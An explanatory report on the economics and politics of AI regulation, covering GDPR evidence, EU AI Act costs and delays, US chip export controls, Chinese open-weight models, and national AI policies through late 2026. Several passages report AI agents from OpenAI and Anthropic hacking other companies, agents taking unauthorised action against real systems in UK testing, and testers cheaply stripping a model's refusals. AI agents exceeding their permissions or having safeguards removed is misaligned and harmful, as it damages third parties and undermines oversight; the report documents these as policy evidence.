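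The estimated loss of innovation from a law can depend heavily on the comparison used. Suppose that European start-ups launch 100 products a year before a law and 90 after it, while American start-ups go from 100 to 110. Comparing Europe only with its own past gives a loss of ten products. Assuming that Europe would otherwise have grown as America did gives a loss of 20. But if the ten extra American products came from founders who moved there to escape the law, the law shifted ten products from Europe to America without reducing the world total.

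### Evidence from older laws

The best-studied case is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It restricts what companies may do with personal data, wherever they are based, and allows fines of up to 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps left the store when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new launches fell by 47.2%. Using a model of the market, they estimated that the drop in launches would eventually reduce consumer surplus, the value users get from apps beyond what they pay, by 32%.

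Such a large loss is plausible only if developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. If developers planned 1,000 apps and knew which ten would be hits, a costly new rule would make them drop the weak apps, and users would hardly notice. If they had no idea which would be hits, halving the number of launches would also halve the number of hits. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of apps reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as launches did, so some of the missing apps would probably have been successful.

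The estimate of how many apps the GDPR drove out is much weaker. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that Google had begun clearing outdated and low-quality apps from its store at about the same time. The decline started in late March 2018, almost two months before the law applied, when 116,654 apps disappeared in one day. Apple's store, which the GDPR covers equally, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the following quarters and had been shrinking at a similar rate beforehand. Apple's apps earn more on average, so more of their developers could have afforded to comply, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

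Some of the effect is real. In October 2019, Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers, and one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs. One in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had gone out of business. Apps also became less intrusive after the law, partly continuing an earlier trend, and the 32% loss does not include the benefit of that extra privacy to users.

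*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared EU and American companies by the venture investment they received, which is money given to young companies in return for a share of ownership. The comparison later included the rest of the world. According to a PR Newswire release from Data Catalyst, an organisation that had supported Wagman's research, the study found 26.1% fewer deals a month in the EU and 33.8% less money per deal. If both declines occurred together, EU ventures raised about half of what they otherwise would have.

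The timing supports their explanation. According to the journal version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, investment fell much more after the law took effect in 2018 than after the EU adopted it in 2016, and it fell most for new, data-related and consumer companies. But the study covers only the first year or so of enforcement, and its results don't show whether investments were lost or moved to America.

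A later study by Jin, Leccese and colleagues, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (2025), found that American investors became less likely to lead deals in the EU or to invest there alone after the GDPR. Lead investors do much of the work of judging a company, so this suggests that Europe lost some of their judgment as well as their money. However, a chart in NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) shows that European investors also made fewer deals in American companies after the GDPR, which a European privacy law doesn't easily explain.

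*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) compares French companies on either side of 50 employees, the size at which labour rules become much heavier. A company with 49 employees is similar to one with 51 except for the rules. According to ITIF (2021), the study used data on more than 150,000 companies from 1994 to 2007 and found that those just below the threshold were less likely to patent anything and responded less when demand for their products grew. A successful invention would have led them to expand and incur the extra costs of regulation.

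Aghion and colleagues estimated that labor rules reduced innovation across the French economy by about 5.4%, which made people worse off by the equivalent of 2.2% of consumption. The lost innovations were all minor improvements. Companies under heavier rules innovated less often but tended to attempt something more radical when they did. The calculation leaves out whatever workers gained from the protections.

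The French result could also apply to AI laws that cover only companies above a fixed size, such as California's SB 53, which has a $500 million revenue threshold. A developer with $480 million in revenue has the same kind of reason to avoid growing past it. However, few AI developers are near that threshold at any time, and the duties are small for a company of that size. A low threshold with heavy duties would discourage far more companies.

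### What the EU AI Act might cost

The dispute over the AI Act's cost began in 2021, three years before the EU adopted the Act. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, calculated that one high-risk product could cost a small business up to €400,000. CEPS (2021), the Brussels research institute whose figures the Center had used, replied that this was too high. Only providers of high-risk AI need a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring a product, and many already have one. CEPS estimated that setting up such a system costs €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it costs €71,400 a year.

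The two estimates are closer than the argument over them suggests. The top of CEPS's range plus one year of maintenance comes to €401,400, so the Center's figure was roughly the worst case for the first year. The two sides disagreed mainly about how many companies would face costs that high. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that European Commission staff left the system's cost out of their estimate because they thought most AI companies already had one. Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's study, said the debate depended on what share of AI would count as high risk. The Commission's assessment put that share at 5% to 15%. The total cost would be three times as high at 15% as at 5%, even though the cost per product would be the same.

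More recent estimates come mostly from industry. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a German AI Association figure of €300,000 a year, about two-thirds of it for certification. TechRound's *Experts Comment* reports a February 2026 survey by ACT, a trade association for app developers, in which 58% of EU and British developers said regulation had delayed their launches. They blamed legal uncertainty for average losses of €94,000 to €322,000 a year. The companies estimated their own losses, and the question as reported covered regulation in general, so it is unknown how much of the delays and losses is due to the AI Act.

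Sharma notes in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that EU negotiators agreed to postpone the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Because of this delay, nobody has yet observed the Act's most expensive rules in operation, and early comparisons mostly measure reactions to an announcement. In healthcare, researchers tracked device approvals, patent filings and venture funding over six years and found no sustained effect in most of their data. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release a new version of its Llama model in the EU because it could not predict how European regulators would act. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined how people who share and discuss models on Hugging Face refer to the law, because researchers knew little about how that community was responding in practice.

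### Rules on uses and rules on frontier developers

The AI Act's high-risk duties depend on what a product does, regardless of the company's size. In TechRound's example, a three-person start-up that sells software for screening job applicants has the same duties as a company with 10,000 employees. Compliance costs of €400,000 would take a fifth of the revenue of a start-up earning €2 million a year. Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a similar bill in 2025, saying it put an "especially onerous burden" on small firms without large legal departments, according to Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork*.

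A compliance cost of $400,000 is less than 0.1% of revenue for a frontier developer that takes in $500 million. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) explains that New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, is aimed at large developers. The paperwork these laws require is therefore very unlikely to stop anyone from building a frontier model.

Delay is a much larger cost. Suppose a new model would bring its users $1 billion of benefits a month. A compulsory test that delays its release by three months costs them $3 billion, even if the test itself costs almost nothing. A duty to publish a safety plan doesn't cause this delay. A government that wants to limit the cost of frontier rules should therefore worry less about the amount of paperwork than about whether developers must wait for permission to release a model.

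In theory, rules on a few developers can also save money for companies that build on their models. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells a general-purpose AI system to companies that turn it into products. If an audit forces the provider to make its system safer, those companies need to spend less on safety themselves. However, an overly strict requirement may drive the provider out of the market.

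### Evidence that regulation costs less than it seems

Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that Europe's technology companies lag for reasons other than digital regulation. The EU still lacks a single digital market, and its fragmented capital markets make it hard for growing companies to raise money. Harsh bankruptcy laws punish founders who fail, and the United States has been better at attracting skilled immigrants. Europe was already behind before it adopted most of its digital rules.

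Her argument convincingly explains the size of the gap between Europe and America. It answers the GDPR studies less well, because Europe's capital markets did not suddenly fragment when the law took effect in May 2018. Her argument and the studies can both be right if old weaknesses explain most of the gap and new rules widen it somewhat. If so, repealing the AI Act would probably not produce a European rival to OpenAI, though it might help some start-ups.

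The economist Michael Porter proposed in the 1990s that well-designed environmental rules can prompt companies to innovate, sometimes by enough to repay the cost of complying. Economists distinguish a weak version of the Porter hypothesis, in which rules stimulate some innovation, from a strong version, in which companies end up more profitable. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer tested the weak version on American manufacturers in 1997 and found that research spending rose after companies spent more on complying with environmental rules, but patenting did not clearly rise. Later research has generally supported the weak version more than the strong one.

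Research on AI companies offers some support for the weak version. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research inside companies, found that employees who work on AI safety and fairness often cite current or expected laws to persuade managers to fund the work. That funding could lead to better tests or safer designs, but it could also go to compliance reports that are never used. The review does not show that the companies earned more as a result.

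Less evidence supports the claim, popular with British politicians, that rules help AI spread by creating trust. In 2025, Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne published a survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 70% thought AI regulation was necessary. Only 46% were willing to trust AI, but 66% already used it regularly.

### Export controls on AI chips

Security measures can also restrict technology, sometimes on purpose. Since October 2022, the United States has limited sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The aim is to slow China's military and its AI developers, so US policymakers count lost Chinese innovation as a success.

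The best recent measurement of the effect comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They counted the cooling units on the buildings, worked out how much heat these could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers could draw. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were inside.

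The result was an estimate of about 113,000 Huawei chips in operation at Horinger, with the combined computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, an American chip from 2022. The total could plausibly be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents. Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and would have only about 12% at the top of the range. Cottier and Bye think only two other Chinese sites are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

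A single site is weak evidence of a country's total, but chip production supports the same conclusion. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei produces about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Both analyses attribute much of Huawei's weakness to the controls. But Chinese chipmakers were already behind in 2022, and nobody can observe how quickly they would have caught up without restrictions. The effect on purchases is easier to estimate. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

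The controls also gave Huawei a protected market. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Chinese customers want more of its chips than it can make. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* adds that Chinese chips now run popular models and are starting to train them. Chip scarcity also rewards developers who get more from each chip. Most of the costs in this debate are not on record, but Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in 2025 after the US government restricted sales of a chip the company had designed for China.

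China is much closer to America in the quality of its models than in its data centres. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the American lead in models at about nine months, up from between three and six months. The controls may have limited the number of people Chinese companies can serve more than the quality of their models. Mark Montgomery, a security expert quoted by Smalley (2026) in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, thinks China's weakness at the frontier led it to spread open-weight models instead. This makes sense for a country short of chips, because foreign users of open-weight models supply the computing power.

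### Savings and risks from Chinese open-weight models

Companies can save a lot of money by switching to Chinese models. Lindy, a San Francisco start-up with 25 employees, was spending more on AI than on salaries. In June 2026 it switched from Anthropic's Claude to a DeepSeek model and cut the cost of running its AI by about 95%, with no drop in the rate of successful calls, according to ifeng's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026). Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, moved its engineers' routine work to Chinese models and cut its AI spending almost in half while its usage grew. These are favourable cases. MIT Sloan reports that, on average, open models from all countries cost 87% less to run than closed ones and achieve about 90% of their performance on release. That may be enough for summarising documents but not for the hardest programming.

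American companies' dependence on these models is harder to estimate. Ifeng reports a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures in which 89% of American companies' spending on open models went to Chinese ones, but open models made up only 4% of all spending on models. Chinese models therefore got about 3.6% of the money. At an 87% discount, that would buy roughly a fifth of the usage. Chinese models handled 53% of worldwide volume on OpenRouter, a platform popular with developers who compare prices, in the week to 22 November, according to figures in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

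On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of two committees in the US House of Representatives called companies' use of Chinese AI models a security danger. Their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) compares the models to the cheap network equipment from Huawei and ZTE that Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. The chairmen had examined three companies: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. In the parts of the report that Bot Mutiny read, the chairmen do not accuse any of the three of breaking the law (*Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*, 2026).

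| Alleged risk | Evidence in the report | Effect of a ban on American companies' use |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaws | Some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics | Removes it from the companies covered |
| Dependence on China | New licences make some large users negotiate separate terms; Beijing has reportedly considered restricting exports of its best models | Removes it, but the companies lose the savings at once |
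| Help for hackers | A new model from the Chinese company Zhipu can build complete cyberattacks; hackers reportedly used a DeepSeek model against South Korean banks | Very little, since attackers can still download the models |
| Copying of American models | US agencies say six Chinese developers harvested answers from American models on an industrial scale | Some, by reducing demand for the copies |

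Sources: House Homeland Security Committee; Bot Mutiny

The evidence is strongest for hacking, where a test and a reported attack support the same conclusion. Bot Mutiny reports that testers spent about $4,400 on computing to reduce the share of harmful requests that Zhipu's model refuses from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. But this danger comes from the published weights, so it would be just as great if Airbnb had never used a Chinese model.

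Dependence on Chinese models is a real concern, but a smaller one than the comparison with Huawei suggests. Airbnb runs its customised Chinese models on servers in the United States, and a downloaded model keeps working even if Beijing stops publishing new ones. DoorDash told the committees that replacing a model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models almost immediately for most other uses. Finding out where Chinese models are used may be harder than replacing them. Anysphere built its main model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

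Some of the savings may also be temporary. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi observes that if the copying claims are true, cheap open models partly rely on research that American companies paid for. Chinese state support may lower prices further, though outsiders can't measure by how much. If Chinese developers raised their prices or American companies could no longer fund new research, the long-term gain would be smaller than today's prices suggest.

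The chairmen's 12 recommendations are narrower than their warnings. They would bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, and would create an "AI bill of materials" listing the models in a product. Companies could keep most of the savings. A hidden flaw would do the most damage in a power grid or a military supplier, and the list would make it cheaper to remove a model later. Both points give the government less reason to impose a wider ban now.

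A wider ban would be expensive because American companies have few good substitutes. In the latest ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. The chairmen therefore also want a national effort to build American open-weight models. Hackers could strip the safeguards from those models too, so the government would be accepting one security risk to reduce another.

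## What national laws and policies pay attention to

The House chairmen warned of several dangers from Chinese models but proposed restricting only some of their uses. Most governments likewise mention more risks than they regulate. To find out which risks governments pay attention to, researchers code official texts. They draw up a list of risks, read each document, and record whether, and how fully, it discusses each risk.

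### What official texts mention

Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, coded reports by AI committees in 18 American states. Governors and legislatures set up these committees to study AI and recommend policy. For each of nine areas, such as health or agriculture, the researchers gave a report 0 if it left out AI's benefits, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for a substantial discussion, and scored risks the same way. Each area could total up to 36 for benefits and 36 for risks. Government services scored 30 for benefits and 21 for risks, and health scored 23 and 17. No committee mentioned any risk in agriculture.

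*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026, including laws, executive orders and bills that had not passed. Both studies used the same list of 24 risks, so their results can be compared. The research column covers 65 documents that classify AI risks.

| Risk | Research on AI risk | State committee reports | Federal documents |
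|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 37% | 16% | 49% |
| Loss of privacy | 59% | 44% | 27% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 40% | 44% | 23% |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 51% | 50% | 19% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 44% | 5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% | 16% |
| Concentration of power | 41% | 16% | 3% |
| AI pursuing aims that conflict with people's | 48% | 0% | 6% |

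Sources: Migineishvili and colleagues; Hung and colleagues

The order within each column is more informative than the differences between columns, because a federal bill may be a page long and cover one subject. State committees wrote about fraud and disinformation about as often as researchers did, but none of their 18 reports mentioned AI pursuing its own aims. If committees raised that risk as often as researchers do, the chance of all 18 reports omitting it would be below one in 100,000.

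The committees had practical reasons for the omission. Eleven wanted to promote economic growth and ten wanted to improve government services, and an agency buying a chatbot needs advice on bias more than advice on loss of control. All the reports also date from 2025 or earlier, before AI agents had broken into real companies and government systems. Business was also well represented. For example, 19 of the 35 outside contributors to New Jersey's report came from industry and three came from civic groups.

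African governments also tend to emphasize economic development more than safety in their AI strategies. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read the strategies of thirteen African countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches, press releases and statements. They rated the emphasis on economic development as high in every strategy, but the attention to safety as high in only two countries (Nigeria and Morocco), medium or medium-high in five and low in six. The risks officials discuss are mostly disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Officials rarely discuss what Iluobe and Selvan call structural risks, which range from the concentration of power in a few companies to advanced systems whose aims conflict with human welfare.

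Some of these priorities come from experience. During Kenya's 2022 elections, altered audio clips and automated accounts helped inflame ethnic tensions. A government that can't provide reliable electricity may also reasonably leave the safety of frontier models to the countries that build them. That argument is weaker for concentration of power, because a country that imports all its advanced AI has the most to lose from depending on a few foreign firms.

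*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 countries that have no frontier developer, including Britain, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. It codes every provision separately, which can show how much legal force a concern has. Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Of the 136 provisions on testing and evaluation, six are binding, and two of those, in the EU and South Korea, apply to the company that built the model. Governments prohibit particular uses of AI nearly four times as often as they prohibit capabilities.

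Among the provisions on risk assessment, 21 mention fundamental rights and another 21 mention cyber risks. Eleven mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and eleven mention loss of control. These countries' policies therefore do cover unrealised dangers, but mostly in the EU's instruments or in work that public bodies do themselves.

### Why mentions are a weak measure of priority

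Two documents can mention the same risk but differ greatly in legal force. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) identified 75 concepts in six international documents and found 18 of them in all six. The six include the EU's AI Act, which carries large fines, and an OECD recommendation that no court can enforce.

A count also depends on which documents the researchers include. Hung and colleagues compared their results with the Delphi panel's ratings, in which experts considered finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks. Only 20% of the federal documents on fraud mention finance, but the collection mostly leaves out general laws, including those that require American banks to prevent fraud whether or not the fraudster uses AI. Hung and colleagues therefore warn that low coverage doesn't prove weak protection. The collection does include part of a law on flood forecasting, because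 the law names AI as a possible subject for research fellowships.

An AI model did most of the coding. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* explains that the project tested five models against six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the rest. The results are more reliable for some risks than for others. MIT's *AI Governance Map* acknowledges that the model misclassifies "governance failure" too often for its high ranking to be reliable, although Hung and colleagues list it among the most widely covered risks. MIT also warns that the map doesn't represent the world's laws, because most of its roughly 1,000 documents are American federal proposals.

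*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a forum post, scored 21 laws, frameworks and company policies on 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average was 0.64. This average can mislead, because a low score may only mean that legislators deal with one problem at a time. Even an excellent law against deepfakes would average about 0.1 (3 divided by 29) if it ignored the other 28 risks.

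The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models contains the duties that matter most to OpenAI and Anthropic, but it takes up only six of the Act's 113 articles. Counting articles would therefore understate the chapter's importance. It is more useful to look at what a government requires and of whom, what happens to those who refuse, and how many people it employs to check compliance.

### The European Union

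The EU's AI Act mainly regulates how people use AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work or school. A larger group of "high-risk" uses remains legal under conditions, including sorting job applications, marking exams, deciding who gets a loan, and controlling critical infrastructure. Providers of these systems must manage risks, document how the systems work, and allow for human oversight.

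Many of these rules respond to recorded harm. For example, Dutch tax officials had used a risk-scoring algorithm that contributed to thousands of false accusations of benefit fraud. Other rules are precautionary, such as the ban on general social scoring, which was not common in Europe when legislators banned it.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the member states added one, with stricter duties for models that carry "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Developers of these models must run tests that include simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They can sign a code of practice to show how they comply, which covers weapons,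 loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. When legislators agreed on these duties in 2024, the evidence for most of those dangers came from tests or arguments.

In 2026 the EU postponed part of the AI Act. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), gives the final dates.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
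| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties; most other rules, including transparency |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes or child abuse material; marking of AI content by systems already on sale |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses such as hiring and credit (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

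Source: European Parliament

According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties for high-risk systems were due to apply. It left the existing bans and the duties for general-purpose models in place.

The official reason, given in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), was administrative: late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law, but Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard in October 2026 and are still writing the others.

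Legislators also weakened a few duties. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI; they only have to take measures to help them learn about it. A narrower definition of "safety component" removes some product features from the high-risk category, such as those that only improve convenience or performance.

The legislators stated that they did not want to reduce protection, but a job applicant whom a biased system rejects in early 2027 will lack safeguards that the original Act would have provided. By contrast, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act is excessive for high-risk systems, and that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time. Both objections can be right, since a delay can leave people less protected now without lowering the eventual cost of compliance.

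The EU postponed its high-risk rules, which address the long-documented harms of discrimination and error, but kept to its schedule for the systemic-risk rules, which address less documented dangers such as loss of control. Cost explains this better than the strength of the evidence does, because the high-risk rules affect thousands of European companies, while the systemic-risk rules affect a few developers, most of them American.

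Recorded harm had a more direct effect on the amendment's new ban. The ban was not in the Commission's November 2025 proposal, and legislators added it after Grok's users had produced sexual images of women and children on a huge scale. It covers any system designed to make such material, as well as general image generators when this misuse is foreseeable and repeatable and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Developers may still build a model that can make such images, provided they take adequate steps to prevent it from doing so.

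### Enforcing the rules for advanced models

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the powers the Commission gained on 2 August. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A developer with €10 billion in revenue could be fined up to €300 million at the 3% rate, while California's law caps fines at $1 million per violation.

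The Commission has few people to use these powers. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Still, Schwab and colleagues found that the European AI Office, which is part of the Commission, was the only evaluation body in the 20 jurisdictions they studied that could act on its findings.

*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal questions to developers on 24 August. The EU's AI rules then faced their first test, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), over incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had hacked other companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about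 whether the EU's AI Act covers those incidents. One difficulty is that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face happened during a test. California's reporting rule did not cover that breach either. Both places have therefore regulated AI products more fully than the laboratories that develop them.

By late November the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents had occurred, whether any had affected the EU, and how they had changed their safety practices. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also reports an open letter from campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, calling on the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. The signatories point out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about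 their own models. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, though a staff of 36 could not do much of this work.

### China

China has binding rules on the content that AI services provide to the public. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, forbid content that incites the overthrow of the state, promotes terrorism, spreads false information or discriminates. Providers must also uphold "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must complete a security assessment and register the algorithm. Officials can order a provider to suspend a service that breaks the rules.

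Since September 2025, companies have had to put visible labels on AI-made text, images, audio and video that might mislead people, and hidden labels in the file data. Platforms must check for these labels and warn users about content that seems AI-made. The rules address deepfakes and fraud, which have recorded victims, but they also help the state trace and control speech. Because one clause can serve both purposes, counting clauses can't show which purpose mattered more to the officials who wrote them.

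Chinese regulators weigh innovation too. Their April 2023 draft rules required AI output to be true and accurate, which no chatbot could guarantee. The final rules only require providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and they exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public. They also state that China gives equal weight to development and security.

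China relies mainly on guidance to address dangers that have not yet caused harm. A national standards committee published the *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The framework covers the risks that AI could help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that it could copy itself, seek power and escape human control. The EU's code of practice covers much the same dangers. But the Chinese framework is not binding, so a developer that ignores its advice on loss of control faces no fine for that alone.

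China's public record also shows only part of how China governs AI. A ministry can call in a company and tell it what to change without publishing anything. Chinese AI companies may therefore face either more or less pressure over dangerous capabilities than the published rules suggest, and outsiders have few ways to find out.

### The United Kingdom

Britain created its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The new priorities include both recorded crimes and dangers that have not materialised, and they leave out bias, which is among the best documented AI harms, so the change was not a move from speculative to observable risks.

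The British institute does technically demanding work. Schwab and colleagues found only two provisions in their sample that call for tests of human uplift, one in the EU's code of practice and the other in the institute's approach. In July 2026 the institute also reported nineteen events, in ten rounds of testing, in which agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. But it has no statutory mandate, so it can't make a company change a model after a bad result.

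Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's planned laws, repeated the aim in vaguer terms. More than two years later, Britain still has no such law, and the business secretary has rejected compulsory testing.

British politicians have been more willing to legislate against harms with identifiable victims. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires online platforms to deal with illegal content, including any produced by AI. In 2025 Parliament made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent. These laws punish people or regulate platforms, most of which have little choice about serving British users. Rules for frontier developers depend more on the companies' cooperation, because they could launch elsewhere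 first.

### The United States from 2025 to late 2026

American federal policy changed direction soon after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. He revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. In June his administration renamed the federal AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

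The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* that July, proposing more than 90 actions. The plan aimed to win a technological race with China by removing regulations, building data centres and exporting American AI. Officials would also delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's voluntary guide to AI risk. The plan also called for federal tests of whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and other weapons, and for stricter screening of customers who order synthetic DNA.

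The administration thus paid less attention to some well-documented harms but continued to focus on dangers that researchers had shown mainly in tests. National security is a better explanation for that choice than a rule of "documented harms first" or indifference to speculative risk, neither of which fits. A model that helps an enemy build a weapon is a military problem, whereas officials treated work on bias and misinformation as a threat to free speech.

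The administration then tried to stop states from regulating AI on their own. Migineishvili and colleagues describe a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, under which states that disobeyed would lose federal money. The Senate removed it from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, citing the cost to companies of obeying fifty different sets of rules. California's SB 53 still took effect the following month.

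Congress has acted on one recorded harm, the publication of sexual images of people without their consent. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes this a crime, including when the images are deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's complaint. Large majorities in both parties supported it.

### The calls to slow down and the Accord

Pressure for wider rules grew in the summer of 2026 after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the government to support tools for deliberately pacing the automated development of AI. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction.

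The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, claiming that the companies' leaders' support for the proposed slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. A court may reject the claim, but the lawsuit shows why companies want a government to set a common pace. A company that slows down alone may fall behind, but agreeing with its competitors to slow down together may break competition law.

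Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act the same month. It would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities, along with systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine *Reason* objected that the bill would criminalise AI systems already in use. In November, Casar prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

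This bill goes further than the other main American proposals and has the least direct evidence behind it, because nobody has observed a superintelligent system. Its supporters can answer that waiting for one would defeat the bill's purpose. The narrower ban has stronger evidence behind it, since developers already report how much of their research AI performs. It would still be hard to write, because AI now does much of the ordinary programming at the leading laboratories, and legislators would have to decide how much assistance counts as AI building its successor.

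The White House chose voluntary commitments. On 29 September, Trump and companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for all AI). Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

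If both deadlines hold, the companies will hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor who starts in December will have no common standard to apply at first. The companies will also be hiring the people who check them, and no law penalises a company that withdraws. Even so, this part of the Accord goes further than SB 53, because California's legislators removed independent audits from that bill. Reports that the NSA has privately held back several models also suggest that the government can apply more pressure than the voluntary text implies.

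### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei opposed a general pause but thought voluntary promises were not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he proposed a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the laboratories. The law would let the government block risky training and would make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

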